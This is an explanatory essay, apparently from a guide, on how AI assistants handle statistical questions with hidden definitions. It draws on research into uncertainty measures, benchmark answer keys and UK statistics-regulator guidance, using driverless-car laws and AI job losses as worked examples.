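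"28 states, and I'm 45% sure" is calibrated but not much more helpful. A user would reasonably conclude that the assistant knows little about state laws, when it has a good count for every reading. An assistant that knew the user meant deployment, but had only an old table, might also be 45% sure of 28. It would need to look for a newer table, whereas the first assistant only needs to say which reading each number belongs to.

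The assistant should therefore give its confidence for each reading, for example "28 states allow some form of deployment, and I'm about 90% sure of that count." If the weights are right, the bare "28" has an average Brier score of 0.45 when given with 90% confidence. With 45% confidence it scores 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%. A labelled count given with 90% confidence has a better score of 0.09.

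If two readings lead to the same answer, the assistant can add the probabilities that the user meant each one. Suppose a user asks whether most states allow driverless cars. The answer is yes under the readings that count 28 and 36 states, and no under the reading that counts 21. If the assistant is almost certain which side of 25 each count falls on, a "yes" that doesn't state its definition is about 70% likely to be right for the reading the user meant.

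Confidence may also differ between readings, and it should be much lower for a count of states that merely don't forbid driverless cars. An assistant that is 90% sure of each of three counts could be as little as 70% sure that all three are right. The figure is probably higher here, because the counts come from one table and tend to be right or wrong together. For instance, if Iowa turned out to have no provision, all three would fall by one.

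### Uncertainty about the reading and about the fact

*Entropy* measures how widely probability is spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. The total entropy of an answer splits into two parts:

H(answer) = I(answer; reading) + average H(answer, given the reading)

The first part, called mutual information, is how much uncertainty about the answer would fall if the assistant knew which reading was meant. The second part is the doubt that would remain about the fact itself.

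In the example, suppose any wrong count is one too high. The true number could then be 28 or 27 under one reading, 21 or 20 under another, and 36 or 35 under the third. The total entropy is about 2.0 bits, of which 1.5 come from uncertainty about the reading and 0.5 from uncertainty about the fact. More research into state laws could remove at most the 0.5 bits, while learning what the user means would remove the other 1.5.

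The answers alone don't show how much of the entropy comes from uncertainty about the reading and how much from uncertainty about the fact. A model with no uncertainty about which reading the user meant could still give the same six numbers with the same probabilities. Its answers would also have 2.0 bits of entropy, but all of it would come from uncertainty about the fact.

Researchers usually call uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge could remove it and *aleatoric* if not. With other kinds of machine learning, they often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. This is harder with an assistant that runs on one model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that treating a single model as if it were the whole set of models makes all its uncertainty look aleatoric, even when the model lacks knowledge.

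Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead of the model:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might be "'This country' refers to the US."
2. The model being tested answers the question several times with each clarification added.
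3. A model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Differences between the answers to different clarifications count as uncertainty about the reading. Differences between answers to the same clarification count as uncertainty about the fact.

Researchers tested whether a method that uses clarifications of a question could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. They ran it with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions for which annotators had written out the different readings. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would give 50%. The method scored 71.7% when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, while asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous scored 55.0%.

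The score rose to 89.8% when the annotators' clarifications replaced GPT-4's, so the main difficulty was finding the readings. That is encouraging for questions about statistics, because an assistant that has traced several published totals to their counting rules already has a list of readings that people use. But if the list leaves one out, the method can't measure the uncertainty properly. For example, an assistant that never considers testing might treat a stray answer of 36 as a sign that it doesn't know the deployment laws.

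### Measures that mistake ambiguity for ignorance

Lorenz Kuhn and two colleagues introduced an earlier and simpler measure, *semantic entropy*, in 2023. A model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning, so "28" and "twenty-eight states" count as one answer. The entropy of the groups is the uncertainty score.

Semantic entropy doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. A model that answers 28 in five of ten runs, 21 in three and 36 in two gets a high score, although each number is correct under some reading. A model that answers 28 in all ten runs scores zero, even if its reasoning left out every other reading. In Hou and colleagues' test, semantic entropy scored 54.9% at detecting ambiguous questions.

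*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why uncertainty measures such as entropy work on ordinary test questions and fail on others. If a question has only one right answer, a model that spreads its probability widely can't have given much of it to that answer, so a wide spread is a sign of ignorance. But if someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen are all right answers. A model that divides its probability evenly between those three has the same entropy as one that divides it evenly between heat, water and sand, although only the first is well informed.

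To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known spread of correct answers. They estimated the spread from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, then checked how well each measure ranked questions by the model's true error. On TriviaQA, where they treated each question as having one right answer, semantic entropy put pairs of questions in the right order 91% of the time for Google's Gemma 3 12B. On two sets of questions with several right answers, it did so 55% and 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of rankings based on disagreement between three different models fell from at least 85% to about 50% on the first of those sets. Many measures tended to rank the most ambiguous questions backwards.

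This result applies only indirectly to counts of states, because Tomov and colleagues studied questions with several acceptable answers and set aside those that a clarification could settle. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, provide more direct evidence. They tested six uncertainty measures with five models on question sets that included ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Errors became much more common as uncertainty rose on clear questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar at low and high uncertainty.

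Researchers asked a model, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels, but the difficulty stops rising after 21. A predictor using semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. When the researchers added an estimate of how ambiguous the question was, the predicted chance of error fell to almost zero.

That is a better estimate of the model's knowledge of the game, but it would be far too optimistic for a user, because the researchers counted an answer as right if it matched any accepted answer. Someone who wanted to know when the game stops getting harder and was told only "256" would still have the wrong number. The estimate of ambiguity was also unreliable, at 0.53 for Pac-Man and 0.44 for a question about how many lines a sonnet has.

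To separate the causes of uncertainty, Goloburda and colleagues used 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked the context needed to answer it. The three models they tested got 65 to 69% of the single-answer questions right. When context was missing, the models overwhelmingly chose an arbitrary reading and answered with apparent confidence.

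No measure of uncertainty was best for every type of question. On the tests with missing context, asking the model to state its confidence worked well, especially for the largest model, Qwen 2.5 14B. That seems to conflict with Wu and Xiao's finding that stated confidence was no better than chance on common words with a special meaning. Models may detect a missing detail more easily than an unfamiliar definition of a familiar word such as "driverless".

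### Tests on newer models

Tomov, Staliūnaitė, Goloburda and their colleagues all used fairly small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2-90B. Their method uses only the question's possible readings, so the model never has to answer the question. The model writes clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and, in one version, estimates how likely each group is. The entropy of these groups is the measure of ambiguity.

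The new method had an average AUROC of 63.3% across three sets of questions, compared with 60.9% for the best method that also compared answers. Hou and colleagues' method was slightly ahead with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AmbigQA, at 72.0% to 71.5%. The new method's clearer advantage was that it needed only between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much output text. Neither approach detects ambiguity reliably enough for an assistant to depend on it alone.

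Nahum and colleagues also argue that comparing answers can hide ambiguity. "What is the tallest building in the world?" might mean the building with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor, and both readings may lead to the same building. An assistant can then name the building without choosing a reading, but it helps to keep track of both in case the user asks how tall it is, because that answer depends on the reading.

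In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. They distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can give. Asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, one model may be able to answer for both the 1967 and 2016 films, and another for only one. The second model may be very confident in its answer because it has no information about the other film.

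For each ambiguous question, Tang and colleagues first tested which answers the model could reliably give when the reading was spelled out. Then they asked it the original question. When GPT-5.5 had to list every plausible answer in one attempt, it gave exactly the right set for 35% of 100 carefully checked questions. An adaptation of Hou and colleagues' method raised this to 50%. The model could give the missing answers when the reading was spelled out, so its failures weren't simply gaps in knowledge.

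In Tang and colleagues' own method, CircleClar, the model takes a possible answer and writes a more specific question to which that answer would be correct. It then answers the new question several times. If it usually returns to the original answer, that answer stays on the list. An assistant could test "36 states" by asking itself how many states allow testing or deployment. The check mostly removes bad candidate answers and can't find readings that the model never proposed. It also lets through factual errors that the model repeats consistently.

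Nikas and colleagues tried to improve calibration by training models further. They compared a model's internal activity on ambiguous sentences and on clear rewrites of them, found the directions in which the two differed, and restricted the training mainly to changes along those directions. The models, which included Llama 3.3 70B and several smaller ones, became much better calibrated, mostly because they were less overconfident, and their accuracy changed little.

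Pushing a model along these directions can also make it report ambiguity where there is none. In one demonstration, a model started calling a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth ambiguous because several people have held the title, although the question said "current". Better calibration also still gives only one number per answer. For the driverless question, it might replace a misleading 90% with 45%, which would be accurate but unhelpful.

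The newest model in these experiments, GPT-5.5, is older than the GPT-6 Astra that Wu and Xiao tested. Newer models may well list readings more completely, so the percentages are best used to compare methods.

### The problem with a single answer key

Developers compare models on sets of questions with answer keys, but many of the questions are ambiguous. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA and more than half of those in another set, FRAMES, as underspecified. When the researchers made these questions specific without changing the answer key, models scored higher, so ambiguous wording had caused some of their earlier errors.

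*A²Search* (2025) gives a figure of only 7% for TriviaQA, but it uses a different counting rule. The 16% covers questions whose wording doesn't settle the meaning, while the 7% covers questions for which a small group of models produced another answer with enough evidence behind it. An ambiguous question doesn't count toward the 7% if none of those models found its second answer.

Questions about pictures have the same problem. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) found that 59% of the questions in one set and 47% in another were ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" doesn't specify height or width, so a model that gives the width can be marked wrong when the expected answer is the height.

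Suppose a test includes the question about driverless states, accepts only one number, and uses each reading in its answer key as often as users mean it. A model that always says "28" earns 0.45 points on average. A model that gives three labelled counts may earn nothing, because it hasn't committed to one. Developers who train models to do well on such a test are teaching them to guess. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it but simply answer it in ordinary use, and this kind of training might help explain why.

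Accepting any valid answer removes the unfair penalty, but the model gains little by mentioning the other readings, because the bare "28" now earns 0.90 points on average. *FinInteract* (2026) tested three models on 200 questions from AmbigQA. Between 55 and 66% of the time, they gave a valid answer to a reading the user in the test didn't intend. A grader that accepts any valid answer would have marked all of those answers correct.

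*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and proposes that the instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. For example, a test might give one point for a right answer, take away three for a wrong one, and give zero for "I don't know". Answering would then raise the model's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure.

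This discourages blind guessing, but it doesn't solve the problem of questions with several readings. A model that is 45% sure of "28" without a label should say "I don't know", even though it is 90% sure of each labelled count. The test also has to accept labelled answers.

Graders can use a separate answer key for each reading. If they average the marks over the three readings, a bare "28" earns at most 0.30 and three labelled counts earn 0.90. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) uses separate keys for finance questions and also scores the basis an answer states for its number. Scoring the basis matters because a grader who checked only whether the evidence supported "28" would accept it, whatever the user meant.

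*Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) uses a language model to judge reasoning on coding tasks. The judge first scores the reasoning, then rates how ambiguous the task is and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity. Poor handling lowers the score, by more when the task is more ambiguous. Good handling avoids the penalty but earns no bonus, so a model can't raise its score by adding warnings to every answer.

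With separate keys, graders can also apply the Brier score to each labelled count. They would need to deduct marks for leaving out a major reading, since otherwise a model could score well by answering only the easiest one.

### Where the weights come from

The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the weakest part of the calculation. An assistant can check the count of 28 against a table of state laws, but it has no similar source for what users mean by "allow". It still needs rough weights to decide whether one reading is enough.

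The assistant can estimate how likely each reading is by generating many clarifications and counting how often each reading comes up, or by prompting a model to rate the likelihoods directly. The second method helps with questions such as whose face is on the ten-dollar bill. Nahum and colleagues point out that this question is more likely to mean the US bill than the Canadian or Australian one. But both methods produce a model's estimates, which may not match what users have in mind.

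Frequencies in published text have a similar weakness. For a question about the name of one princess in *Frozen*, Wikipedia mentions gave Elsa a weight of 0.67 and Anna 0.33 in Tomov and colleagues' data. Likewise, deployment counts may be common in print because an industry association publishes them, not because most people who ask about driverless cars mean deployment.

The best evidence of which reading a user intends would be a record of what earlier users said when an assistant asked them what they meant. Even that would describe the average user rather than a particular one, such as a haulier who has mentioned an empty cab.

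A figure such as 45% can look more precise than it is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, notes that numbers can imply precision and that words may be better when no precise probability is available. For example, "Most people who ask this probably mean deployment" is vaguer than "50%", but it better reflects what the assistant knows.

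The assistant can also decide to give more than one reading without settling on an exact weight. Suppose it thinks that between 40% and 70% of users mean any form of deployment. The bare "28" then has a 36% to 63% chance of being right, so "90%" is too high throughout the range. The chance that the user means something else is between 30% and 60%, far above the 10% at which a second reading became worthwhile in the earlier example.

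Stating which reading each answer assumes avoids the problem almost entirely. "If you count any form of deployment, the total is 28" is equally likely to be right whether half of users mean that or only a tenth. Nahum and colleagues' results suggest that estimating how likely each reading is also adds little to detecting ambiguity, since their average score was almost the same with and without the model's estimates.

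To decide which reading to put first, the assistant needs only a rough order of likelihood.

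## Writing the answer

A good reply starts with the answer under the definition that best fits the user's purpose and says in ordinary words what that answer measures. It then gives other useful figures, each with its own definition, followed by any remaining disagreements and the dates of the sources. Many users stop reading early, so the first two sentences should give them a true answer and some idea of what it covers.

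### Do most states allow driverless cars?

Suppose a user asks this without explaining why. A good reply takes about 120 words:

> The answer is narrowly yes if you count every state that allows regular use of driverless vehicles and not just tests. There are 28, although some set conditions, such as having a driver aboard for the first few months. Two of them cover only commercial vehicles or roadworks trucks, which leaves 26 for cars. If you mean states that generally let these vehicles run with nobody aboard from the start, the answer is no, because there are only 21. Of the 22 states outside the original 28, eight allow only testing. The other fourteen have no specific rules, and people disagree about whether that makes driverless cars legal there. I counted these states from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's July 2026 table, so the figures leave out later changes.

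The user asked about cars, so the reply excludes Louisiana and Virginia. That leaves 26 states, the smallest possible majority. The reply uses the word "narrowly" because the answer for cars could change to "exactly half" if IIHS has misclassified even one of those states. It also identifies who did the counting, because a user who searched the table for "28" wouldn't find it.

Here is a poor reply that picks one total:

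> Yes. 36 states allow driverless cars.

That total includes the eight states that allow only testing. "Yes, 28 states do" would be better, but it would still be wrong for someone who meant cars with nobody inside.

Another poor reply avoids that mistake by not answering:

> It depends on what you mean by "allow" and "driverless". State laws vary and change often, so it's best to check the rules in your area.

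All of this is true, but with two words changed it would be just as true of cannabis or fireworks. The user learns that there are several definitions, but not what they are or which ones make the answer yes.

### How much to include

An answer to the question about most states needs to give both readings because they lead to opposite conclusions. One sentence is enough if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. If a user asks whether any state allows driverless cars, an assistant can say, "Yes, several do, including Arizona and Texas." One sentence is also enough when the user has already chosen the definition, for example by asking for the *official* unemployment rate in October. Adding the broader rates would make the official figure, 4.1%, harder to find.

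The good reply says "eight more states" allow testing instead of giving the total of 36. This shows how the groups fit together, whereas listing 21, 28 and 36 can make them look like three competing answers to one question. A user who has seen 36 elsewhere can still get it by adding eight to 28.

The safest label for a reading is a plain description of what it counts. "States that allow only testing" is better than "states that lag behind", and "nobody aboard from the start" is better than "truly driverless", which implies the other definitions are fake. Even "strict" and "loose" can imply that one rule is more careful than another. If a Teamster and an industry lobbyist would both accept the label, it is probably neutral enough.

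A table helps when the user has to compare four or more figures, or when the figures differ in several ways, such as period and population. But the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) found that statisticians typically describe uncertainty better in written bulletins than in data tables. An assistant's table should therefore have a column for the counting rule. If the rule is in a footnote, people who copy one row into an email will leave it behind.

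### How many jobs has AI cost in the US?

This question is harder because nobody has measured quite what the user is asking about. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a count by Goldman Sachs economists of layoffs that companies attributed to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a much larger estimate of the shortfall in white-collar jobs, from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. A good reply might use both:

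> Nobody has a reliable total. The nearest thing to a count is Goldman Sachs's figure of about 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That leaves out jobs that companies quietly stopped filling, and their explanations for the layoffs may not be right. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. AI may account for part of that gap, but so may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. You can't add these figures, because some jobs may be in both and the larger one isn't limited to the effects of AI. Researchers still disagree about how much AI has reduced employment overall.

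Goldman's figure is a running total of announcements, so it still counts a worker who lost a job in 2024 and found another a month later. The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number of white-collar jobs, about 31.9 million, and the number on the 2005 to 2019 trend line, about 33.4 million. A trend drawn through different years would give a different gap, so the choice of years is part of the counting rule.

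Adding the layoffs to the gap from trend would count the layoffs twice. For example, an invented firm had 100 office workers and would now have 110 on its past trend. Instead, it laid off five, blamed AI, and hired nobody, so it has 95. The gap from trend is 15, which already includes the five layoffs, so adding them again would wrongly give 20. If other firms then created office jobs for those five people, the gap across all the firms would shrink to ten, but the count of layoffs would still be five.

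"Attributed to AI" may also cover more than one cause. Lichtenberg quotes Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, who said in April that AI is taking the money for jobs whether or not it is replacing the workers. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres could truthfully name AI as the reason, even if no software does their work. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, begins a sentence with layoffs "attributed to AI" and ends it with "208,000 roles slashed", so anyone who quotes only the end loses the attribution.

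The word "missing" in Axios' headline is loaded in a different way, because it suggests that the 1.5 million jobs ought to exist. The Burning Glass Institute subtitled its report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", so an assistant that saw only the subtitle and the total might blame AI for the whole shortfall. The researchers have some evidence that points to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the wider economy that share hardly changed. But they caution that AI may not fully explain the shortfall.

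A user who wants more detail could get a table:

| Figure | What it measures | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208,000 | Announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI | May 2023 to October 2026 | Lichtenberg, on Goldman Sachs |
| 11,000 a month | Goldman's estimate of net jobs lost in industries affected by AI | As of June 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| 1.5 million | Shortfall in white-collar jobs from the 2005–2019 trend, whatever the cause | Published November 2026 | Irwin and Brown |
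| 319,000 | Construction jobs exposed to data centres, above the normal trend | Since 2022 | Lichtenberg, on Goldman Sachs |

Lichtenberg warns that the 319,000 and 208,000 figures aren't comparable, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. One is a count of announcements and the other is an estimate of growth above a trend. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished.

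The last sentence of the reply, on what researchers dispute, is based on studies like these. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a 2026 paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth fell after 2023 in occupations where workers used AI heavily, but they detected no effect on employment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Both could be right, since new graduates are a small part of any occupation and a study of whole occupations could easily miss a drop in their employment.

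### How readers react to qualified figures

All these qualifications may reduce people's trust in the answer less than an assistant's developers might fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people saw a number alone, some saw it with a range, and some saw it with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words without a range.

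Pont goes further in *How to communicate uncertainty in statistics*, saying that openness helps build trust and citing research from the UK's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence. An experiment by economists at that centre supports a more modest claim, that openness about uncertainty doesn't reduce trust. In *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, Ana Galvão, James Mitchell and Johnny Runge gave some people only the headline estimate of UK economic growth, and gave others the estimate with its uncertainty in words or pictures. The extra information improved understanding and made people less likely to take the estimate at face value, without reducing their trust in the data.

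These experiments tested uncertainty about a single quantity, such as last quarter's growth. An answer that gives several counting rules might seem more like a disagreement between experts, which could be worse for trust. In a 2020 review of research on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects on audiences, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

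If the same holds for statistics, an assistant should avoid writing "Sources disagree, with estimates from 21 to 36 states." That sentence would also be false, since all the counts come from one table. Writing "28 allow regular use, and another eight allow only testing" shows that the figures are compatible. How far this protects trust is a guess, because it hasn't been tested on people reading an assistant's answers.

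Spiegelman and Conrad found that people often skip dense definitions, so half a sentence of definition next to the number may help readers more than a careful paragraph at the end.

### Advice from the UK's statistics regulator

OSR handles complaints about how politicians and public bodies use statistics, and many of them depend on a hidden definition. In late 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that "debt is falling". OSR's *A new definition* explains how the regulator investigated the claim. Whether it was true depended on whether debt included the Bank of England, whether it was measured in cash or as a share of GDP, and which period Sunak meant. A revision to GDP had lowered the ratio of debt to GDP in recent months, and official forecasts showed it falling some years later.

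OSR judged how an ordinary person would take the claim, rather than stopping at "it depends". Most people would have thought that debt was already falling or that the government's decisions had lowered it, and neither was true. An assistant can likewise list the possible readings, choose the one most people would take from the words, and answer under that reading first.

Sunak also claimed to have cleared the backlog of asylum decisions by the end of 2023, when 98,345 applications were still waiting for an initial decision. The government meant only the "legacy" backlog of older applications, and counted it as cleared because each case had had some sort of initial review. A good reply to "Did the government clear the asylum backlog?" would begin with "No, not in the ordinary sense", give the figure of 98,345, and then explain the narrower claim.

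Under OSR's working definition, a use of statistics is misleading if it communicates a descriptive statement that the wider evidence wouldn't support, "despite otherwise being an accurate statement". Suppose interest rates fell from March to April but were still higher than in January. "Rates fell from March to April" is accurate, "rates are falling" could mislead, and "rates are at an all-time low" is wrong. OSR's *Misleadingness* gives a real example of a wrong claim, in which the Conservative Party said it had increased school funding by at least £5,150 per pupil, when funding had risen by £150 *to* £5,150. An assistant should call that a mistake and not discuss definitions.

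The word "descriptive" keeps the regulator out of arguments about what the government ought to do. OSR found that people who complain about a misleading figure sometimes object to the argument it supports rather than to the figure itself. If a user makes the same kind of complaint, calling the 208,000 misleading because they think AI will be good for workers, the assistant can explain what was counted without taking a view on whether they're right about AI.

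The working definition also applies only to questions of significant public interest. Kyle Adams, a doctoral student who worked with OSR on it, pointed out that this condition is about when the regulator should step in, not what "misleading" means, because a small audience can also get the wrong impression. The condition makes even less sense for an assistant, which usually has an audience of one. OSR enforces its standards for public bodies mainly by looking into individual cases, according to its *Transition Guidance* (2025). That works for a prime minister's speech, which an opponent can report. But only the user sees most chatbot answers, so the assistant has to get the wording right the first time.

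General warnings don't help much. OSR's *Communicating uncertainty in statistics* criticises phrases such as "caution is needed" for not telling people what to be careful about. The UK Health Security Agency told readers not to use its raw data on COVID-19 cases by vaccination status to estimate how well vaccines work, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people differed in their risks, behaviour and how often they took tests. "You can't add these figures, because some jobs may be in both" is a similarly specific warning.

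Even a specific warning can fail to prevent misuse. The television channel GB News compared the groups anyway, and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom intervened. Humpherson reports in *Whose line is it anyway?* that the High Court upheld Ofcom's right to intervene and cited the agency's warnings, which helped to show that the programme had misused the data. An assistant can make misuse a little harder by putting the rule and the number in the same sentence, so that anyone who copies the sentence takes both.

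### Faults of wording

An assistant that has learned to look for definitions may start to quibble. Suppose a user asks whether US employers have announced fewer job cuts this year than last. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 692,510 through November 2026 and 1,170,821 for the same months of 2025, so the answer is "Yes, about 41% fewer." These cuts are plans, and some won't take effect for years. Procter & Gamble, for instance, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Raising this wouldn't change the answer, because the report counts announcements in both years, but it would matter if the user asked how many people had already lost their jobs.

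Some replies give the answer too late. An assistant might explain how Goldman tracks layoffs and how economists draw trend lines before saying, in the fourth paragraph, that nobody has a reliable total. Developers can catch this by checking whether the first two sentences answer the question.

False precision often comes from arithmetic that the sources don't support. Multiplying Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month by the 42 months from May 2023 through October 2026 gives 462,000, but the estimate was for about June 2026, and nobody has shown that it holds for the other months. An assistant might also try to update the 208,000 by adding Challenger's count for November. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts that month, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The sum would be 228,992, which neither Goldman nor Challenger has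 published, and Challenger's own total since 2023 is 214,218.

OSR notes that rounding helps to avoid spurious accuracy, and "about 214,000" is precise enough for a count of announcements. But rounding can also hide the answer, as when someone asks whether *most* states allow driverless cars and is told "about half the states."

An invented definition is the error users are least likely to catch. Excluding November, Challenger's total through October is about 193,000, some 15,000 below Goldman's for roughly the same period. An assistant could easily write that Goldman "uses a broader definition of AI-related layoffs", which sounds plausible but has no source. It should say instead that the reason for the difference is unknown.

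An assistant could make the same mistake with "white-collar", because Irwin and Brown don't say which jobs the term covers. It might define the term as "managers, professionals and office staff". But 31.9 million is only about a fifth of employed Americans, and managers and professionals alone make up roughly two-fifths, so the researchers must be using a much narrower definition. The assistant should look for that definition in the researchers' report before explaining the term.

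## Testing whether an assistant notices hidden definitions

A developer can ask an assistant whether "How many states allow driverless cars?" has more than one meaning, or ask the question itself and see whether the assistant mentions the other meanings. The second test matches how users ask questions, and models did much worse on it in published tests.

*Knowing but Not Showing* compared how often models recognise ambiguity with how often they ask about it, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When ten models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models were just told to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, which is a bad sign for assistants that search the web.

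The gap may be smaller than it looks. Most models called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from saying "ambiguous" too readily. The researchers also looked only for clarifying questions and refusals, so a reply such as "28 states, or 36 if you include testing" would have counted as a plain answer. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

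People often called a question ambiguous because of its scope, such as whether "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is about a continent or a single battle. Models gave this reason much less often. This matters for statistics because a hidden definition can also be a question of scope, such as whether "allow" includes testing.

### Finding an ambiguity when told to look

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested whether four models could find ambiguities in business tasks. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with three of four kinds of ambiguity: imprecise definitions, missing context, conflicting information and unclear language. For example, one task required a product to achieve "broad market adoption" without defining what would count. The researchers gave the models definitions and examples of all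 four kinds, and told them to find exactly three in each task.

On imprecise definitions, every model had an F1 score above 0.93. F1 combines *precision*, the share of a model's flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models had a lot of help in reaching that near-perfect result. Every task contained three of the four kinds, so they only had to work out which one was absent. Picking kinds at random would be right 75% of the time on average. A model that reported an imprecise definition in every task would have an F1 of about 0.87, since 23 of the 30 tasks contained one. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged which kind was absent in 4 of the 30 tasks, and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat did in 15. Every task was ambiguous, so the results don't measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

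*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when documents disagree about a claim. Its benchmark, ConflictBench, combines five existing datasets into 2,293 claims with documents attached. For 1,280 of these claims, at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 90% of these conflicts and correctly reported no conflict in 98% of the other cases.

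AmbigDocs, one of the five datasets, is about different things that share a name. It supplied 291 conflicts and 360 controls. To make a control, the researchers added two random documents from unrelated questions to a claim and a document that supports it. The three models they tried got at least 98% of these controls right, which isn't very impressive because a page on another subject could hardly contradict the claim. The controls from ConflictingQA, another of the datasets, use real web pages about the same controversial question, and the models got only 71% to 86% of them right. There are just 79 of these harder controls, but they are much closer to what an assistant finds when it searches.

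ConflictBench also doesn't distinguish a difference in definition from a factual error. If two pages give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, the figures may be from different dates, or one may be wrong. The benchmark counts both cases as conflicts, so a high score doesn't show that a model could explain why the figures differ.

A developer could make an assistant look for ambiguity routinely, not only on request, by running a separate check before every answer. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes such a check, which makes small changes to a question without rephrasing it. The method separated ambiguous questions from clear ones better than methods that compare repeated answers or paraphrases. Using its results to ask the model again with added evidence also improved answers to underspecified questions.

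### Raising a problem unasked

Liu and colleagues also tested what models do when nobody mentions conflict. They gave three models documents that disagreed and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject. They then scored each report in three steps:

1. Break the report into separate claims.
2. Label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim.
3. Calculate the share of claims that have documents on both sides.

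A report with six claims, four of them in conflict, would score 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Lower is better, because a claim that acknowledges both sides should have no document against it. A companion score measures how evenly the documents are split.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.513 with no instructions about disagreement. Telling it to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered the score to 0.504, and detailed rules lowered it to 0.502. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the detailed rules, scoring 0.558 instead of 0.539. About half of the claims were therefore one-sided regardless of the instructions, which suggests that adding a line about definitions to an assistant's system prompt may not help much.

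The scoring may be partly to blame. If a report says that one source gives one figure and a second source gives another, the method can split the sentence into two claims and count each as one-sided. It could also penalise "28 states allow regular use, and another eight allow only testing" if one of the documents gives a total of 26. That would wrongly teach an assistant not to distinguish regular use from testing.

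Telling a model about specific conflicts worked better than giving it general instructions. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them where the documents disagreed, and asked them to answer again. On the questions with conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One model had chosen the University of Phoenix as the country's biggest university. When shown that the answer changes if online students don't count, and that the question doesn't name a country, it switched to "It depends on which country you are in." Another model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but it changed its answer because several documents said that chewing it was illegal too.

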